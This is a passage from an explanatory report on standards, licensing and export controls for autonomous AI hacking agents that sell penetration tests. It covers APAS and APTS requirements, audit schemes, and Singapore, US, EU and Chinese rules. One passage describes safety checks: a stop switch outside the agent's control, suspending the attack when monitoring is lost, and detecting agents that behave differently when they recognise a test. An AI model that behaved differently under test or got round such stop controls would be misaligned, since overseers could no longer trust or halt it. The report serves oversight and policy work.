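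An independent list can still be a bad one. APAS grades lists in three strengths:

- BS-1: the owner supplies an inventory or a list of what is in scope.
- BS-2: the evaluator directs the search and extends it beyond what the agent found.
- BS-3: a separate discovery tool, which doesn't share the agent's way of searching, produces the list.

The owner's list can be much less complete than the agent's. XBOW's agent found 530 endpoints where the customer's team had expected 30 at most. An agent that tested only a list of 30 could report full coverage and leave 500 untested. The Alliance requires at least BS-2 for its higher claims. If a vendor combines several sources and only one of them covers any important part, the vendor can't describe the result as stronger than that source.

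The Alliance bars vendors from publishing any coverage percentage as an APAS result, including the 95% and the 57%, until a profile defines how to calculate it. A profile is a companion document for a particular kind of test, and none existed when the Alliance published the standard. For now, vendors have to describe their coverage in words.

That restraint is sensible because an endpoint is a crude unit. The password-reset page counts as one tested endpoint whether the agent sent it a single request or worked through the whole reset process as two different shoppers. The declaration therefore has to include how deeply the agent tested each area. Even a count of 200 out of 200 endpoints wouldn't show what share of the flaws the agent had found.

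Results also vary between runs. For most of its stronger claims, the Alliance requires vendors to measure the variation, and it gives the Jaccard index as one possible measure. The index divides the number of findings that two runs share by the number of different findings in both:

**J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|**

If one run reports ten flaws, another reports eight, and six appear in both, there are 12 different flaws in total and the index is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5. Before testing, the vendor must decide how many runs to do and how to combine their results. It could report all 12 flaws or only the six that appear in both runs, but it can't run the agent five times and present only the best result.

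These rules also make a clean report more useful, because a vendor whose agent finds nothing has to list the roles, pages and boundaries the agent tested, what it skipped, and how many runs support the conclusion.

### How far an auditor may rely on the result

APAS has three reliance outcomes. R1 evidence can supplement a penetration test but can't replace one. An auditor can use R2 evidence directly, for example to widen the coverage of a human test or to check a repair. R3 evidence can replace part of a required test only if the profile, the evaluator and the auditor's rules allow it.

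Under R3, the vendor's evidence package must also be complete enough for the auditor to use without the vendor's interpretation. The claim must state who is accountable for its accuracy and what recourse the auditor has if the evidence is wrong. That would give a buyer more than the standard contracts of the four vendors discussed earlier, which mostly limit what the vendor owes. A test that used only one login can't replace a test of access controls, because the lamp shop's flaw appears only when one shopper tries to open another's order.

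Vendors must state each claim in a code with eight parts. The Alliance gives this example:

**APAS BB-T2C / X3-C4-Q4 / E3 [P-022] {R3}**

In the code, BB means the agent had no access to source code, and T2C means it was gathering evidence for compliance. X3 and C4 mean it worked without human help, Q4 means it produced a package ready for an assessor, and E3 means it crossed from one security zone into another. P-022 identifies the declared conditions, and R3 is the reliance outcome. A vendor that uses the code in marketing must print a plain-language version just as prominently.

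Each claim applies only to the configuration that the evaluator examined. If the vendor materially changes the model, its instructions or its tools, the claim lapses until an evaluator examines the system again. This protects customers from relying on an evaluation of an earlier version, but it will be expensive in a market where OpenAI replaced its leading hacking model within months. XBOW, which uses several models, would have to keep the same models for certified tests or pay for repeated evaluations.

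### Vendor authorship

People from companies that sell penetration tests wrote much of both standards. OWASP's page for the *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS) lists two project leaders, Jinson Varghese Behanan and Shikhil Sharma, both from Astra. Astra also presents APTS on the waiting-list page for its own autonomous product. The four people the Cloud Security Alliance credits on APAS all work for Terra Security, which sells penetration tests carried out by AI agents.

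Vendor staff know how these products fail, and few other people have built one. But vendor staff could, without bad intent, write requirements that their own products already meet. Buyers can't easily detect this, because a requirement that suits one company's design looks the same as one chosen on its merits.

Astra's side has responded to the concern. SecuritySenses' *A Discussion on OWASP Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS)* (2026), a conversation with Varghese, explains that Astra started the standard but OWASP governs it and anyone may contribute. The standard's text and discussions are public, and the project lists 14 contributors. This makes a self-serving requirement easier to challenge if outsiders are willing to spend the time.

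APAS, which the Alliance publishes, requires a steward independent of any single vendor, a process that no vendor controls, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. It also forbids calling a standard neutral if it was "authored or controlled by a market participant". Read strictly, that rule counts against APAS, since every credited author works for one market participant, Terra. The Alliance could reply that it is the publisher and isn't a vendor. It would have a better answer if the next version credited auditors, customers and a competitor of Terra.

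### Conformance without certification

APTS has no certification body, compulsory audit or fee. A vendor may assess itself, use an internal team or hire an outside assessor, and OWASP treats all three as valid. OWASP's *Assessment and Certification*, written for a related standard on software supply chains, states that OWASP doesn't certify vendors, verifiers or software. Others may offer certification as long as they don't present it as official.

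Self-assessment keeps the standard affordable for small companies and for firms that build agents to test their own systems. It also lets two vendors claim Tier 1 after very different amounts of checking. Astra concedes that a claim without evidence is no better than marketing. OWASP's *Evidence Request Checklist* gives buyers a short list of documents to request, and a vendor that has done the work should be able to supply them quickly.

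A buyer who writes APTS into a contract should also attach a dated copy, because the text can change without a new version number. A later copy of OWASP's summary lists 13 advisory practices instead of ten but is still numbered 0.1.0. That particular change is harmless, since advisory practices don't affect conformance.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's standard, APAS, the evaluator of any system in which the agent leads the work must be organizationally separate from the vendor and disclose its financial ties. No one may issue a certificate until the Alliance has published a guide for evaluators, the relevant profile and a data format for the results. None of these existed on November 4. A vendor that advertises "APAS certified" based on the core document alone is violating the standard.

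APAS also leaves out continuous testing, which many of these companies sell. A company whose service runs all year can make a claim only about a bounded engagement within it, such as one week in March. This limit makes sense for evidence, because an auditor needs to know which test produced the report. APTS fits continuous services better, because Tier 2 covers recurring tests and tests that start automatically after each software release.

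The largest omission in APAS is an assurance of safety. The Alliance states that an APAS evaluation doesn't by itself certify a system's safety, containment or resistance to misuse, and it forbids vendors to present the evaluation as an assurance that the system is safe to deploy. APAS does include demanding safety rules. The stop switch has to work outside the agent's control, and an evaluator must test the whole process, from a person giving the order to stop to the attack ending. If the platform loses contact with its monitors, the agent has to suspend the attack. Evaluators must also compare runs that the agent recognizes as tests with runs that it doesn't, and a material difference in behavior limits the rating.

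The disclaimer is honest, but it leaves buyers without a certificate for safe operation. OWASP's standard covers safe operation, but OWASP certifies nobody, and the certificates the Alliance plans to issue exclude safety. A careful buyer has to hire its own assessor to check the APTS requirements that matter most to it, or run the drills itself.

### Early adoption

APVISO's *Autonomous Pentests With Proof* advertises self-assessed conformance with version 0.1.0 of APTS, which is the clearest public sign of adoption, though a small one. The customer picks the tier for each engagement, with Tier 1 as the default. This makes sense if a higher tier switches on more approvals and checks, but many Tier 2 requirements concern how the vendor builds and runs its platform, which a customer can't change by selecting a tier. Someone choosing Tier 3 should ask which controls that choice adds.

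APTS had also collected 714 stars on GitHub. Users give stars to projects that interest them, so the count measures attention rather than use. Nobody can issue an APAS certificate yet, so its adoption can't be measured by counting certified products.

### CREST, CHECK and the payment card industry

Many companies buy penetration tests because an auditor, a regulator or a customer demands one. The long-standing schemes that define an acceptable test were written with human testers in mind, and neither new standard can change those schemes' rules. The Alliance states that even its strongest claim doesn't require an auditor or another scheme to accept the result.

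CREST, an industry body, assesses testing companies and examines individual testers. Under its guidance on defensible penetration tests, suitably skilled people should scope the work, carry it out and sign it off. A member company can use an agent as one of its tools, but the accreditation still belongs to the company and the certificates to its staff. Buying an agent from a vendor therefore doesn't give a customer a CREST test.

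CHECK is stricter. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs the scheme for tests of government systems and critical infrastructure. The centre approves companies, and a qualified team leader has to lead each test. An agent might do much of the work under the leader's direction but can't replace them.

The payment card industry has the most detailed public rules on penetration testing. The June 2024 version of its data security standard, PCI DSS 4.0.1, requires companies within its scope to have internal and external penetration tests at least once a year and after significant changes. The tester can be an employee or an outside firm, but must be qualified and organizationally independent. The industry's 2017 penetration testing guidance describes such a test as a manual process that may include automated tools.

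None of these card industry rules mentions an autonomous agent as the tester. They clearly allow a qualified person to direct an agent, check its findings and take responsibility for the report. Cobalt's service, which has a human tester in every engagement, fits that description more easily than a test that a developer starts from a web form and nobody reviews. An assessor could still accept such a test if the customer's own staff were qualified and independent, but could reasonably refuse it because of the word "manual".

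Buyers should read vendors' compliance claims closely. APVISO advertises evidence for requirement 11.3 of PCI DSS version 4.0, but in that version 11.3 covers vulnerability scans and 11.4 covers penetration tests. The company may have kept the number from the previous version, in which 11.3 covered penetration tests, or it may be promising only to support the scanning requirement. A customer who assumed the claim covered its annual penetration test could learn during an audit that it did not.

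## Licensing, export control and other government rules

A vendor that ignores OWASP or CREST may lose some customers, but one that breaks a law can face fines or more severe penalties. Computer-crime laws mostly punish attacks that have already happened. Other laws apply before an attack, controlling who may sell penetration tests, which hacking tools may be exported and what AI companies must do about dangerous models. Legislators wrote most of these laws before anyone sold an autonomous hacking agent. Whether the laws cover such an agent often depends on whether the customer receives a copy of the software or only uses it online.

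### Singapore's license for penetration testers

The Parliament of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2018) requires a license to sell penetration tests, which are services that look for weaknesses in a computer's defenses and compromise them. Anyone who sells or advertises one without a license faces a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both. An unlicensed seller also can't sue a customer who refuses to pay, but this has little effect on vendors that charge in advance.

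Applicants and their directors must be "fit and proper", and the regulator can refuse a license on national security grounds. For each job, a licensee must record the customer's name and address, who provided the service, the date and the type of service, and keep these records for at least three years. The regulator can suspend or revoke the license for breaches, or impose penalties of up to S$10,000 per breach and S$50,000 in total.

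Singapore's government started its licensing system in 2022 with no quality requirements and is now adding one. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework*, licensees have until December 31, 2026 to get a national cybersecurity certificate or the international equivalent, ISO/IEC 27001. In return, licenses will last five years instead of two.

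Overseas companies need a license if they serve the Singapore market, as the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore confirmed in its *Industry Consultation on the Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022). The Cybersecurity Services Regulation Office's *FAQs* (2022) explain that serving the market generally includes having customers in Singapore, so one customer there may be enough to require a license.

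A vendor with no human testers doesn't appear to be exempt either. The act covers services provided by a "person", which in law includes a company, and doesn't require a human to type the commands. An applicant must show relevant qualifications or experience, but one supervisor's résumé can be enough. The duty to record who provided the service is harder to apply to an agent. In 2021 the agency proposed that the record also include an identity card number for an individual or a registration number for a company, so a vendor could perhaps list itself as the provider. The record would then not show which model ran the test or whether anyone supervised it.

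A vendor has a better chance of avoiding the license if it argues that it sells a tool rather than a testing service. Singapore's Parliament exempted sellers of security programs that users install without the seller's help. The exemption could cover an agent that runs entirely on the customer's own machines. A vendor might lose it by sending an engineer, even to help a beginner install the agent safely.

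A hosted agent probably needs a license. The exemption doesn't fit a hosted service, because the customer installs nothing. The vendor's machines also select the attacks and carry them out, so it is hard for the vendor to argue that the customer is testing its own system with a rented tool. But no published guidance settles the question, and the agency's new license conditions don't mention AI.

Singapore's recent statements on AI don't settle the question either. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA advisory on risks associated with frontier AI models* (2026) describes advice issued in April to organizations defending themselves against AI-assisted attacks. In October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering further measures as AI systems become more autonomous.

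The license would do little to expose a dishonest customer. If a rival of the lamp company ordered a test of shop.example, the vendor would have to record the rival's name, but neither the act nor the license conditions expressly require the vendor to check who owns the shop. The record would help the police afterward if the name were real.

The license is more useful against careless vendors. Its conditions require "due care and skill", so the regulator could act against a company whose agent repeatedly attacked strangers' systems, without proving that anyone intended a crime. The agency has also dropped a plan to require a separate data protection certificate, partly because testers may see little personal data. It should revisit that reasoning for agents that can read thousands of shoppers' orders in one run.

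### The 2013 rule on intrusion software

Export controls require permission to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Many of these controls follow lists agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries, not including China, that coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods. The lists have legal force in a member country only once that country adopts them.

In 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", which they defined as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take or change data or run an outsider's instructions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the US Commerce Department agency that regulates dual-use exports, the controls covered the platforms that command and deliver intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.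 The main concern was companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

In 2015, the bureau proposed its version, which expressly included network penetration testing products, and security researchers objected. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's software might have needed a license to explain to that company how to exploit it. Explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office could also have required one, because US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export. The bureau held the proposal back after receiving hundreds of comments that its terms were too broad, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Imposes New Export Controls*.

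Wassenaar's members narrowed their rule on intrusion software in 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes exclusions for technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and for products limited to basic software updates. The members also replaced broader wording about products for operating and communicating with intrusion software with the term "command and control". DLA Piper's *BIS interim final rule* (2021) explains that the new term was meant to cover those products only when they are used maliciously.

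The United States adopted the narrower version through an interim rule in 2021 and a final rule in May 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It also created an exception that, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, lets exporters send most cybersecurity products to most users without an individual license. The exception has tighter limits for some buyers, including the Chinese and Russian governments. Exporters also can't use it if they have reason to know that the buyer will attack a system without the owner's authorization.

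EU Regulation 2021/821 imposes the same kind of control. Happe and colleagues report criticism that both the Wassenaar rule and the EU regulation hinder routine work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and running international bug bounty programs.

These definitions fit some hacking agents much better than others. An agent that changes an order number in the lamp shop's web address doesn't need intrusion software. An agent designed to write exploits that get around Linux's defenses, and then to control the machines it enters, is much closer to the controlled platforms. A general model such as GPT-6 Astra wasn't specially designed for that purpose. GPT-6 Cyber is harder to classify, because OpenAI trained it to find and validate exploitable flaws. The customer's report should usually be safe to send abroad, because the disclosure exclusion covers communication with those responsible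 for fixing a flaw.

### Whether remote access counts as an export

Suppose a company in Shanghai uses its browser to order a test from an agent running in Virginia, and no copy of the software leaves the United States. As of January 2026, the bureau didn't consider providing cloud computing services to be an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If the vendor sent the company a copy to install, that would be an export.

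Singapore's license has almost the opposite gap, since it probably covers hosted agents but exempts many installed ones. Neither system covers an agent offered as a free public download.

| How the user gets the agent | Singapore's license | US export control |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Probably required | Online use was not treated as an export as of January 2026 |
| Software the user installs without help | Not required | Sending it abroad is an export, though the exception may apply |
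| Free public download | Not required, because nobody pays for a service | Published software is generally exempt |

On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill to close the US gap. The bill, printed with its debate in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's remote access to an item covered by US export law if the secretary decides that its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Representative Michael Baumgartner gave "accessing tools designed for offensive cyber operations" as one example, which suggests that a hosted hacking agent could be covered.

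Baumgartner told the House that the bill was about users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text refers to any "foreign person". A French lamp company that used an American agent could be affected if the secretary made the necessary finding. The department would still have to write the rules before any controls took effect.

After the vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, Latham & Watkins reported. IAPS's paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that a separate Senate version, S. 3519, defines the cloud infrastructure it covers too narrowly. If the wording covers only rented computing power, it will not cover a finished hacking service.

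The Commerce Department has since issued a regulation that restricts China's remote access to advanced computing, which Kurland (2026) describes in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. The rule could make it harder for a Chinese group to train or run its own hacking model on rented American chips. It is less clearly relevant to someone who orders a single test through a website.

EU law leaves more room to treat remote access as an export. Regulation 2021/821 defines exports to include making controlled software available electronically to people outside the EU. A regulator could argue that a vendor in Amsterdam does this when a customer in Singapore uses its hosted agent. The vendor could answer that the customer receives only the results and not the software. The definition doesn't settle the question, so a vendor whose agent may be on the control list should ask its national export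 authority.

### The Pall Mall Process

France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with the spread and irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a UK intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought such tools.

The Pall Mall Process (2025) produced a "voluntary and non-binding" code of practice for governments. The UK government says more than 27 countries have supported it. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) found little evidence that any of them had changed their behavior. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven of them, including France. But a government can tighten its own purchasing or licensing without driving out every spyware company, so their presence is only a rough measure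 of the code's effect.

A second code, for industry, is in preparation. techUK (2025) invited vulnerability researchers and exploit developers to contribute. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins* describes an effort to define responsible behavior for companies whose tools can strengthen or undermine security. The Tech Accord was still waiting for the code when it published its 2026 findings.

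The process currently has little direct effect on authorized hacking services, because its founding declaration excludes consensual work such as penetration testing from its definition of "hacking-as-a-service". That exclusion is sensible only if the target has really consented. An industry code could help by requiring companies to verify permission before an attack.

Critics doubt that the most troublesome companies will follow a code. The Record reported complaints that participating firms such as NCC Group and YesWeHack weren't the ones causing concern. A Lawfare critique adds that the measures of "responsible use" remain unclear and that government action might push the market underground.

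### The EU's rules on AI and product security

The EU AI Act places its main duties in this area on model makers. Under Article 55, the maker of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, includes cyber risk among the systemic risks these makers must address.

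These duties are binding and apply to American companies that offer such models in the EU. But the act doesn't require them to check each user's identity or permission to attack a target. A maker could reduce the risk through an access program like OpenAI's Daybreak or in another way.

A platform vendor that only connects a harness to someone else's model generally doesn't count as that model's maker, though its duties could change if it substantially retrained the model. Penetration testing also isn't on the act's list of high-risk uses, so the act regulates GPT-6 Cyber much more directly than a hacking service built on it.

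The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. As CERT-EU notes, duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents began in September 2026, and full compliance is due by December 2027. An agent that customers install would normally count as a product, as would any remote service it depends on. An agent that customers use only through a website may fall outside the act.

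If a criminal exploited a flaw in the installed agent, the vendor would have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it. The warning could limit the harm from a vendor breach. The duty covers only flaws in the vendor's own product, so the vendor wouldn't have to report every flaw the agent found in a customer's shop. An authorized test doesn't count as active exploitation under the act, because the system's owner has given permission.

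Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, treats penetration testing as a managed security service. The national laws that implement it require medium-sized and large providers to manage their own security risks and report serious incidents. Together, these laws give regulators several ways to act against an insecure vendor, but none is designed to stop a customer from ordering an attack on a rival.

### Binding, proposed and voluntary rules

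Chinese rules in force since September 2021 forbid anyone to give undisclosed information about flaws in network products to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. A foreign-hosted agent that tests commercial software on a Chinese company's server could break this rule, because its harness might automatically send a newly discovered flaw abroad. China's Cybersecurity Law also forbids supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks.

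Britain has its own version of the Wassenaar controls but no general license for penetration testers. Its AI Security Institute tests powerful models with their makers' cooperation. This testing gives the government information about the models but no general power to decide who may use them.

| Rule | Status | Effect on a hosted hacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's license | Binding | Probably covers a vendor with customers in Singapore |
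| US intrusion software controls | Binding | Online use was not treated as an export as of January 2026 |
| US rule on remote computing, November 2026 | Issued | Mainly concerns China's access to advanced computing |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January 2026 | Could allow controls on foreign users |
| EU Regulation 2021/821 | Binding | Unsettled if the customer never receives the software |
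| EU AI Act | Binding | Mainly regulates the maker of the underlying model |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding in stages | Clearer for installed products than for websites |
| Pall Mall code for governments | Voluntary | No direct duty on a vendor |
| China's vulnerability rules | Binding | May restrict sending newly found flaws abroad |

None of these rules expressly requires a model maker to vet everyone who wants help with hacking. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still make the detailed decisions about access.

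### The dispute over licensing

Supporters of licensing point to how much damage one unvetted user can do, citing the hacker who broke into more than 100 companies' websites for about $5,000 without a large organization behind him. Critics reply that he used an agent anyone could download, so a license for commercial vendors wouldn't have stopped him but would have added costs for companies that test honestly.

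The disagreement depends largely on how many criminals would switch to another tool. Suppose one new customer in 10,000 would use a commercial agent to cause $2 million of damage. That is an average of $200 per customer, so a $100 check on each one is worthwhile if it catches every criminal and none finds another way to attack. If 80% of them do the same damage with a free agent, the check prevents only $40 of damage per customer, less than its cost. With these invented figures, the check saves more than it costs only if fewer than half of the criminals switch.

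CERT-EU's experience supports the critics. Its staff built a system of hacking agents from publicly available models within weeks, and CERT-EU warned that hostile states and criminals could do the same. But its staff were experts, and a beginner might still prefer a polished commercial service. Licensing would be most useful if paid agents remained much more capable than free ones.

The history of the 2013 rule supports both sides. Critics can cite it as evidence that a rule about spyware can easily interfere with people who fix software. In 2015, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because the Wassenaar controls made it legally difficult to handle exploits. Researchers in several countries had to worry about rules aimed mainly at surveillance companies.

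Supporters of export licensing can point out that it gave governments power over those companies. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export license of Hacking Team, which sold surveillance software to governments. German prosecutors later charged former managers of the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Turkey without the required license. Governments also showed with the 2017 changes that they could narrow a badly drafted rule without abandoning it.

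Licensing doesn't always prevent abuse, however. Israel licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, which gave officials a chance to review the buyers, but governments still used it against journalists and activists.

The comparison with spyware also has limits. Officials can examine each buyer when a spyware company makes a few large sales to governments, but a hacking service may sell thousands of small tests, and a government review of every $1,200 order would take longer than the test. Licensing the vendor once and requiring it to check each target would be more practical.

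Singapore already licenses vendors this way but does not explicitly require them to check targets. Small firms have complained about the cost and work of certification, even though the rules are fairly light. The agency said it would study alternatives for them but kept the requirement. A small testing firm may therefore pay to have its own security certified without anyone checking whether its customer owns the target.

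Singapore's regulator could add that check without a new act, because it can change license conditions. It could also require vendors to report how many orders they refused because the customer couldn't prove permission. Those figures would give both sides better evidence than they have now, though they wouldn't show how many of the refused customers were criminals or what they did next.
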